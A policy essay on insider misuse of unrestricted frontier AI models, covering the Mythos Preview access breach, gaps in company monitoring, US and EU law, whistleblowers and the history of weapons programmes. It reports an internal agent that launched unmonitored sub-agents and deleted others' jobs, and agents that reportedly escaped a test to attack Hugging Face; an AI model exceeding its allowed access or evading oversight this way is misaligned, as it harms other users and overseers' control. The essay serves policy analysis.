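People other than a company's leaders could also use its unrestricted models. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They found the model partly through details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. A source said that the group had been using the model regularly, though not for hacking, and backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration.

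Access began on the day Anthropic launched its programme to share the model with selected defenders, according to attacksurfaceai. Anthropic's August report describes what appears to be the same episode, in which contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the company's models. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview running without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

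Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access only from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Thezvi adds that Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low. The intruders did not need to steal the weights to use the model, but because it ran on Anthropic's own machines, the company could end their access as soon as it learned of it.

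Theft of the weights would be worse, because a thief could run the model indefinitely. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying a file of several terabytes takes longer and is easier to detect. But its security standard does not cover state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines broadly as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

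The exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. Ailabwatch calls it dubious for this reason in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical 2025 comparison of AI companies. It also argues that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider can often hack an employee's account. Ailabwatch says Anthropic added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it could not have met the old version.

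The argument that insider risk extends to outsiders seems right, at least where one compromised account is enough. The requirement for a second approval weakens that argument somewhat, and in August 2026 Anthropic said it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. These steps help most against theft, and less against an employee who is allowed to run a helpful-only model and asks it harmful questions.

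Other companies' security looked no better in 2025. Ailabwatch found that Google DeepMind claimed only a moderate level of security and that OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could stop. xAI said it could keep out motivated attackers without state backing, which Ailabwatch considered very implausible. On the day xAI made that claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

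By 2026, attacksurfaceai put the leading companies at about the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is supposed to stop criminal gangs and insiders, so the rating is probably too high for a company whose own standard excludes many insiders from the threats it covers. The essay proposes stricter protection for internal models that are riskier than the public ones, beginning with a full list of a company's models. The proposal is modest, but Anthropic's experience with its contractors suggests that compiling the list would be harder than it sounds.

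### What colleagues, logs and customers would notice

Colleagues are probably the best protection against secret weapons work at a large developer. They can see what others are running, ask questions and go to the press or a regulator, sometimes with legal protection. Anthropic said in an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview that it had given its technical employees access to passages it removed from the public version of a risk report. Senior people at the company have also argued over whether to raise its risk rating, according to one of Anthropic's models, which the company had asked to review the August report against internal messages and documents.

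Misuse inside an AI company is hard to recognize because employees also have innocent reasons to ask about weapons. Safety testers do it every day, using models that have no refusals. More than 60% of the conversations that Anthropic's search flagged as high risk came from its own teams. A colleague who saw another would naturally assume it was a test.

Logs have a similar weakness, because companies design much of their internal monitoring to catch a misbehaving model. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main system looks for signs that a model is deceiving its user, sabotaging a task, weakening security or avoiding oversight. A model that faithfully helped a malicious executive might do none of these things. Where separate monitors for bioweapons work are running, they would be more likely to detect this help.

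Even Anthropic's main monitoring system has gaps. In one case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that were also unmonitored and could act without asking permission. Staff noticed because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents. It also plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models, though Thezvi judges that it is not close to achieving this. Complete logs would help against a rogue employee, but the company's leaders decide who reads them.

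Customers would notice almost nothing. A developer can run an unrestricted model internally, or exempt one customer from the limits, while everyone else's version keeps refusing as before. Outside evaluators see only the versions the company gives them. They can measure how dangerous a helpful-only model would be if misused, but their tests don't show who has access to it.

None of the cases described here involves a developer secretly turning its model to weapons work. The contractor platforms and the hacking tests were failures of control, the people who got into Mythos Preview reportedly did not use it for hacking, and the outlines of the exemptions for governments and companies were public. The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that it has not happened, since even large accidental lapses stayed hidden for months.

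Whether a company could keep this secret depends mainly on how many people were involved. A weapons programme that involved whole departments of a large developer would probably leak. Two or three people with permission to use a helpful-only model could ask it about weapons for weeks and have a good chance of going unnoticed, particularly if their jobs included safety testing. Discovery would be even less likely at a small company with a capable model, no published risk reports and few employees outside the founders' circle.

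## Who must be told, and what does the law forbid?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union directly forbids a company from removing the safety limits on its own model. A few laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain risks and accidents to a government office. Weapons law is older and much stricter, but it applies to weapons and the people who try to make them, whatever tools they use.

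To compare these laws, suppose a large AI company in California makes a version of its best model that no longer refuses dangerous biology questions. It turns off the classifiers that would block the answers and gives access to a few dozen employees, but to nobody outside the company.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The company in the example is a large frontier developer.

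The company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon is one of the listed causes. The framework must address risks from internal use and describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

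The act sets no minimum safeguards. The company decides what to promise and must then keep its promises. If its framework says that biology classifiers run on all internal traffic, turning them off breaks the law, but doing so is probably legal if the framework allows exceptions for research. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason.

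The company doesn't have to announce the altered model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count. Neither does access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. That exception seems to cover contractors like Anthropic's, who worked with the biology filters off.

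Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company altered the model in early February and assessed the risk, the office might receive a summary by the end of April. The act doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. The office must restrict it to staff who need to see it, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

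Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act defines incidents as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, deaths or injuries after someone tampers with the weights or loses control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Removing a model's safety limits is therefore not an incident. If an executive used the resulting model to plan a weapon, these definitions would not require a report until somebody was hurt.

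The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more useful. A company that told the public it screened all biology requests, while knowingly exempting its own leaders, would face legal trouble if anyone found out. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which might well excuse an honest oversight such as the omission of contractors from Anthropic's February 2026 report.

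Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties but faces no fine under this act. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter for models like Claude Gov.

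### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), says the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules. That could make New York's law stronger than California's in practice, because a financial regulator is used to examining companies.

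The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The outcome for the company in the example is probably much the same as in California, where a regulator may learn something but the public will not.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
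| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible for newer models since August 2026, for older ones from August 2027 |

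The fines in the EU's AI Act are much larger. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

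The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into procedures. EU regulators assume that a company following the code is complying with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the act still binds it. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories report a model's risks and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office before placing the model on the market. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights.

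Whether these rules apply to the company in the example depends on what it sells. The act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and under its preamble, purely internal use generally does not count as putting a model on the market. A model used only inside the company is therefore probably exempt. If the company already sells another version of the same model in Europe, a regulator could plausibly argue that the duty to reduce risk extends to the internal copy, though this argument is untested. The act mentions risks from a model's development as well as its use, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life.

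Even if it succeeded, the public might hear little. Under Europe's rules, the disclosures go to regulators, whereas California makes companies publish many of theirs (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

### When a private person strips a downloaded model

Now suppose that a private person downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. This person owes no report under any of these laws.

California's duties depend on how much computing the person used. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 took Anthropic's researchers about 2,200 chip-hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is

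2,200 × 3,600 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

This is about 1/30,000 of the threshold. The stripped model may still count as a frontier model because the original training counts towards its total, but the person who altered it isn't a frontier developer.

European law has the same result, but through a different rule. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model whose pre-training took 6.7 million chip-hours, the threshold would be about 2.2 million chip-hours, a thousand times what the work on GLM-5.3 required.

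Both thresholds use computing power as a rough measure of danger. That is reasonable for building a model, but it misses the danger of stripping one, which takes little computing power. The Palo Alto startup that sells a stripped GLM-5.3 seems to fall outside California's frontier law unless it has also trained a huge model of its own. The original developer keeps whatever duties it had, but it can't report on copies it can't see. Governments could restrict the publication of powerful weights, though none of these three laws does.

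### Federal policy in the United States

Federal policy relies mostly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to let the government and "trusted partners" examine new models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order disclaims any intention to create mandatory licences or permits. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the government can have up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with those partners.

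The review would miss the company in the example for two reasons. It begins when a company plans a release, and this company plans none. It also covers only models with "advanced cyber capabilities" (quoted in Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*), as measured by a classified test, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. The review reportedly exempts open-weight models too. If so, that is a serious gap, because nobody can recall such a model after its release.

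Calling the framework "voluntary" somewhat understates the pressure on companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the administration had already put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, for fear that foreign adversaries would use it against American targets. It had also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Both interventions concerned who would receive a model from its developer, not what the developer did with it internally.

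In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since accepted. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date.

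An auditor who could see every internal version of a model, and the list of people allowed to run it, might well find the altered copy in the example. But the auditors have no deadline, and much of the commitment concerns models that misbehave on their own, for example by hacking into systems. An auditor looking for that might not check whether executives are misusing a model that follows their instructions.

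Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on the point that matters most here, which is whether anyone checks a model before the company's own staff use it:

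- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, had Republican sponsors and aimed to replace the patchwork of state rules.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, again with independent organisations doing the checking. A model that stays inside the company would seem to need no approval.
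- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet standards set by the government.

Of the three, only SAFE clearly covers the example. Even then, evaluators would have to treat a stripped copy of a tested model as a new model, and someone would have to tell them the copy existed. The draft's liability rule would help less because it covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, and a model that helps an executive design a weapon is doing what the executive intended.

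Testing before internal use has support outside Congress. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). But Trump still opposed federal AI legislation that month, and SAFE has one Republican backer. Even if SAFE passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

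### Where weapons law begins

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality depends on purpose, so the same flask of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons workshop. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar test to toxic chemicals. Unlike the biological treaty, it also has inspectors, who visit declared chemical plants.

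These treaties bind governments, which must then pass laws that apply to people. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, extends that obligation to every member of the United Nations. Each must prohibit non-state actors, including companies and individuals, from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.

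American criminal law has two main offences for biological weapons. The more serious, punishable by life in prison, is to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. The lesser, punishable by up to ten years in prison, is to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can prove this lesser offence without showing that anyone planned an attack.

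Congress added the second offence in 2001, and an earlier case shows why it was needed. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Owning them was not then a crime unless he meant to use them as a weapon, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. The law now treats an unrestricted model roughly as it treated those bacteria then. Owning one is legal, and whether a person commits a crime depends on what they intend and do with it.

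If the leaders of the company in the example did want a biological weapon, removing the model's limits would still not be an offence, because a file of weights is neither an agent nor a delivery system. Asking the model how to make a pathogen more dangerous would generally not be an offence either, though the transcript would be good evidence of intent. Prosecutors could charge an attempt once an executive took a substantial step towards the weapon, such as ordering materials for it. Companies that screen DNA orders might notice at that stage. Holding the finished agent would be a crime even if nobody turned it into a working weapon.

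A conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, so two executives who agree to build the weapon could face conspiracy charges before either orders anything, but an executive working alone with a model almost certainly could not. If AI lets one person do work that used to take a team, prosecutors lose some of the early charges they could have brought against the team, as well as teammates who might have testified.

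The pattern is similar for other weapons. In the United States, making or possessing a chemical weapon carries a sentence of up to life in prison, or death if someone dies as a result. For a radiological weapon, the sentence is at least 25 years. The main hacking offence is accessing a computer without permission, so a person may generally use an unrestricted model to attack their own network. The June order also directed agencies to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

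Responsibility is less clear when nobody ordered the attack. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from a test. OpenAI now faces a class action under California's computer-crime law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no defence.

People who supply an unrestricted model to others are mostly safe from prosecution unless they know what the others are planning. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. Posting a model with its safety limits removed for anyone to download would not normally meet that test. Removing the limits for a friend who has described a planned attack would very likely meet it or count as aiding the crime.

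### Protection for employees who speak up

All these laws depend on someone finding out, and in the example only employees could. California's act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but they don't have to show that the company broke a law, which is important because removing the limits may not break one.

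An engineer or biologist outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. It gives them weaker protection if they report conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. The company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These are fairly strong rules for the people they cover. Federal law has no equivalent written for AI companies, although a draft bill from June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US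 Federal*.

A related dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 concerned how far safety staff may go in talking to outsiders. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement on 9 October, it said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

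The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

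OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks they mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company may have good reasons to control what information is shared outside it, particularly details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But a colleague who watched this happen might understandably hesitate to tell an evaluator about an unlisted version of a model.

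California's act would give that colleague little protection, because its list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators, even evaluators the company has hired. An employee who discovered the altered model in the example would have stronger legal protection if they reported it to the Attorney General, who can investigate but might find that the company had done nothing illegal.

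## Why did such weapons once need a national programme?

Nearly everyone who has built nuclear, chemical or biological weapons for large-scale use has worked for a government. A government can pay for factories, bring hundreds of specialists together, shield them from the law and keep paying them through years of failure. A private group can get only a small part of this from an unrestricted AI model, mainly expert advice. How much that advice matters depends on what held earlier programmes back.

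### What governments spent

The United States built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 through the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Roughly four-fifths of the money went to the industrial sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%.

America's biological weapons programme began in the same war on a much smaller scale. President Roosevelt approved it in May 1942 with an initial budget of $200,000, and George Merck, president of the drug company Merck & Co., ran it. Merck told the Secretary of War in *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare* that the new agency could have built its own laboratories but chose to coordinate existing people and facilities, which was quicker, cheaper and more secure. Work began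 at 28 universities. More than a dozen government bodies, from the Department of Agriculture to the FBI, helped, as did British and Canadian scientists, giving the programme a pool of experts that a private group does not have.

The Army's offensive work at Fort Detrick in Maryland ran from 1943 to November 1969, according to the Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015). NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, a history from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, puts the investment in facilities and equipment at more than $40 million by March 1945. About 4,000 people worked on the programme by the end of the war. The Manhattan Project cost some fifty times the $40 million invested in these facilities and equipment.

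The American biological weapons programme expanded again in the 1950s, and President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969. The best-known study of why such programmes struggled is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She puts American spending at about $700 million over 27 years and argues that it produced only a small arsenal, which largely failed to meet the military's requirements.

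Others rate the results more highly. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, ranks the American and Soviet programmes as the largest and most advanced ever organised. Nixon's scientific committee considered the weapons unreliable and useless, but the heads of the armed forces considered them reliable. Calling the American programme a failure therefore seems too strong, though it was slow and expensive for what it produced.

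The Soviet programme was by far the largest. It began with a secret decree in 1928, and in 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, as cover for much of the work. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* estimates that about 65,000 people worked at 40 to 50 sites, roughly 30,000 of them for Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly describes five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

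These numbers are uncertain. Some estimates put the staff closer to 40,000. Much of the detail comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States. American agencies thought Alibek exaggerated how much the programme could produce, but visits to its plants after the Cold War revealed very large capacity.

The Soviet state gave the programme much more than money. The KGB, its security service, guarded the sites and spied on the staff. Scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and the Ministry of Justice kept special courts for the programme's legal affairs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the programme cost about $35 billion over six decades, and argues that the new generation of weapons the Soviets wanted never got past exploratory research. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists,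 credits the programme with considerably more success.

Iraq's programme may be a better guide to what a small organisation could manage. Early work in the 1970s achieved little, and the government restarted the programme in 1983. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on it, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the number at about 100, possibly because they count different kinds of staff. The United Nations' *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes it as much smaller than Iraq's chemical and missile programmes, and says it was the last to start and the most covert. The programme cost more than $80 million in its final five years, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that the weapons it produced were ineffective.

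Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen national biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. South Africa spent 12 years and more than $30 million, and ended up with poisons for assassinations. Government backing has therefore not been enough to make a biological weapons programme succeed.

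### What private groups managed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the most ambitious private attempt to develop biological weapons, spending about six years and $10 million on it. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and recruits with science degrees. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo without causing any known casualties. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that its biological work failed at every stage.

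Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes the cult's biological staff as novices, because they had a general scientific education but no practical experience of the work. The leaders punished failure harshly, so members reported false results. The cult also lost practical know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security, according to Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of her book.

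The cult then used sarin, a nerve gas, to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where it also injured thousands. The same leaders had run the biological effort, so bad management alone can't explain why it failed. The chemists had an easier task in one respect, because a chemical doesn't have to be kept alive and generally behaves the same way each time. But even they failed to produce the gas on the industrial scale the cult had planned.

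The police did not stop Aum's biological work. The group had years to try again, but it lacked people who could work out what was going wrong. A capable model might, at least in principle, offer advice on that.

The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people and injured 17. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, where the old weapons programme had been based. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and some people still doubt that Ivins was responsible.

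If the FBI is right, Ivins did alone what a rich cult could not. But he had about two decades of experience with anthrax, legal access to the bacteria and a well-equipped laboratory, all at government expense. The case suggests that a single expert does not need their own national programme if they can use what the state has already built. It provides little evidence about what someone without these advantages could do.

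Less ambitious attacks have needed less skill. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. The attack, supervised by a nurse, put 45 people in hospital and killed nobody. In 2018 an Islamic State supporter in Cologne made ricin, a plant poison, before a tip about his online purchases led police to arrest him. Beginners have evidently long been able to use common bacteria and simple toxins, but no private group is known to have made a biological weapon that killed on a large scale.

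### Tacit knowledge

The leading explanation for these failures is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Someone who has read a book about cycling will still fall off at first. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes recognising that an experiment looks wrong and knowing which of many small things to change.

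Eden and colleagues, summarising Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, describe two kinds of tacit knowledge. An expert could put the first kind into words, but does so only when working beside a learner and noticing what the learner doesn't know. The second kind can't be put into words because it is unconscious or too complex, and learners pick it up through long practice with people who already have it.

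A large project is harder still because no single person knows how to do all of it. The knowledge is spread across a team of specialists, and some of it exists only in the way they work together. It also fades if people stop practising or the team breaks up. Familiarity with one organism may not carry over to another. Eden and colleagues give the example of a controversial influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The published article was eight pages long and could hardly contain everything the team had learned.

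Some of the best evidence comes from programmes that tried to repeat their own work. The United States and the Soviet Union suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites or teams. They had the documents, the money and, in many cases, the original staff to consult, so someone with only the documents would presumably do worse.

Management can make all of this better or worse. About a dozen agencies had a say in the American programme, and they disagreed about its purpose. The Soviet programme had four levels of secrecy, and Smithson reports that new scientists were told not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Such rules protect a secret, but they also stop people from learning from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that every covert programme faces this conflict and that it constrains small groups as well as large ones.

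Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with her, studies how scientists produce and share knowledge. In the 1990s, Western governments worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Vogel argues in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that people had a poor understanding of how such skills would move. A scientist who emigrates alone leaves behind the colleagues, equipment and routines that made the work succeed.

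However, tacit knowledge can spread between private groups when people move between them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how drone attacks by Mexican criminal cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly combat drones. Most of the rise in attacks came before those reports, so the training can't have caused it. But the case suggests that groups will go to some trouble to get practical experience they can't get from reading.

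Lack of skill may not have been the main obstacle everywhere. Cross and Carus argue that governments mostly lost interest in biological weapons because they saw little military use for them. If so, working weapons were scarce partly because governments put little effort into making them. Armies also wanted weapons that they could store, transport and rely on in battle, while an attacker who only wants to cause panic needs none of this. The budgets of national programmes therefore probably overstate the cost of a crude private attack, though they may be a better guide to the cost of a weapon that would reliably kill thousands.

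### Whether kits and machines have replaced the skill

Most of these cases are more than 30 years old, and laboratory work has changed since then. Companies now sell kits with the ingredients already measured and tested, so a beginner can skip steps that once took practice. Other companies make DNA to order or carry out whole experiments for a fee. Machines do some of the repetitive work that used to require manual skill.

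Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 reviews, asked whether the argument about tacit knowledge would survive CRISPR, a gene-editing method first described in 2012 that made precise genetic changes much faster and easier. Eden left the question open, but suggested approaching it by asking how often a new tool fails, why it fails and which skills its users still need.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools rarely automate a whole task. Somebody still has to prepare the materials, notice machine errors and adapt the procedure to the local laboratory. Even trained scientists have trouble with unfamiliar equipment. This seems right for difficult new experiments, but less so for routine work, where students now regularly do what once required a specialist.

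Paid services pose a harder problem for her argument, because the customer can buy a result without learning the skill behind it. But the customer must still choose what to order, check what arrives and combine the parts. The supplier may also screen the order or ask what it is for.

AI has reopened the argument about tacit knowledge. Cross and Carus cite two 2025 papers, by Brent and McKelvey and by Luckey and colleagues, which argue that people have exaggerated how much the need for such knowledge protects against misuse of AI. In October 2025, Cross and Carus considered AI's effect on beginners untested and unproven. They quote a University of Cambridge researcher who expects AI to help most with design, but calls the move into the physical world a "significant pinch point" because real-world testing remains unavoidable.

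Much of this disagreement is about how much tacit knowledge could be written down. A journal article can't answer follow-up questions, but a beginner can describe a problem to a model, discuss what happened, and get a likely cause and the next thing to check, much as they would from an experienced colleague. If beginners mostly lack what a colleague could tell them, the barrier is weaker than it was, but a model will help much less if they mainly lack practice. The historical record isn't enough to settle which they lack, but researchers can settle it with trials in which beginners attempt laboratory work with and without a model.

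### How the obstacles differ by weapon

Knowledge matters most where materials are easy to get. The Iraq Survey Group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. It described nuclear and chemical programmes as needing vast facilities, expensive equipment and a lot of money, while a biological programme depended above all on trained people.

| Weapon | Main obstacle | What advice from a model could lower | What it could not supply |
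|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Material | Gaps in physics and engineering knowledge | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants to make them |
| Radiological | Material | Some planning | The radioactive material and safe means of handling it |
| Chemical | Both material and skill | Gaps in chemical knowledge, some fault-finding | Controlled ingredients, equipment and safe working conditions |
| Biological | Skill | Reading the science, planning, some fault-finding | Practised hands, a working laboratory and real tests |
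| Cyber | Skill | Most of it, since the model can do the work itself | Access to some isolated systems and inside knowledge of them |

Nuclear weapons needed a national programme because producing the fissile material required factories, as the Manhattan Project's budget shows. Perfect advice in 1942 might have saved the designers months, but the government would still have needed the factories. Much of the basic physics has been public for decades, yet private groups still have no practical way to produce the material. Theft is more plausible, but advice would do little to help a group get past guards.

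Chemical weapons fall in between. Aum had enough chemical skill to kill with sarin, but its plan for industrial production failed. Governments also restrict some of the ingredients under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A model might help a chemist who already has the ingredients and a suitable laboratory, but it can't provide either or protect the chemist from an accident.

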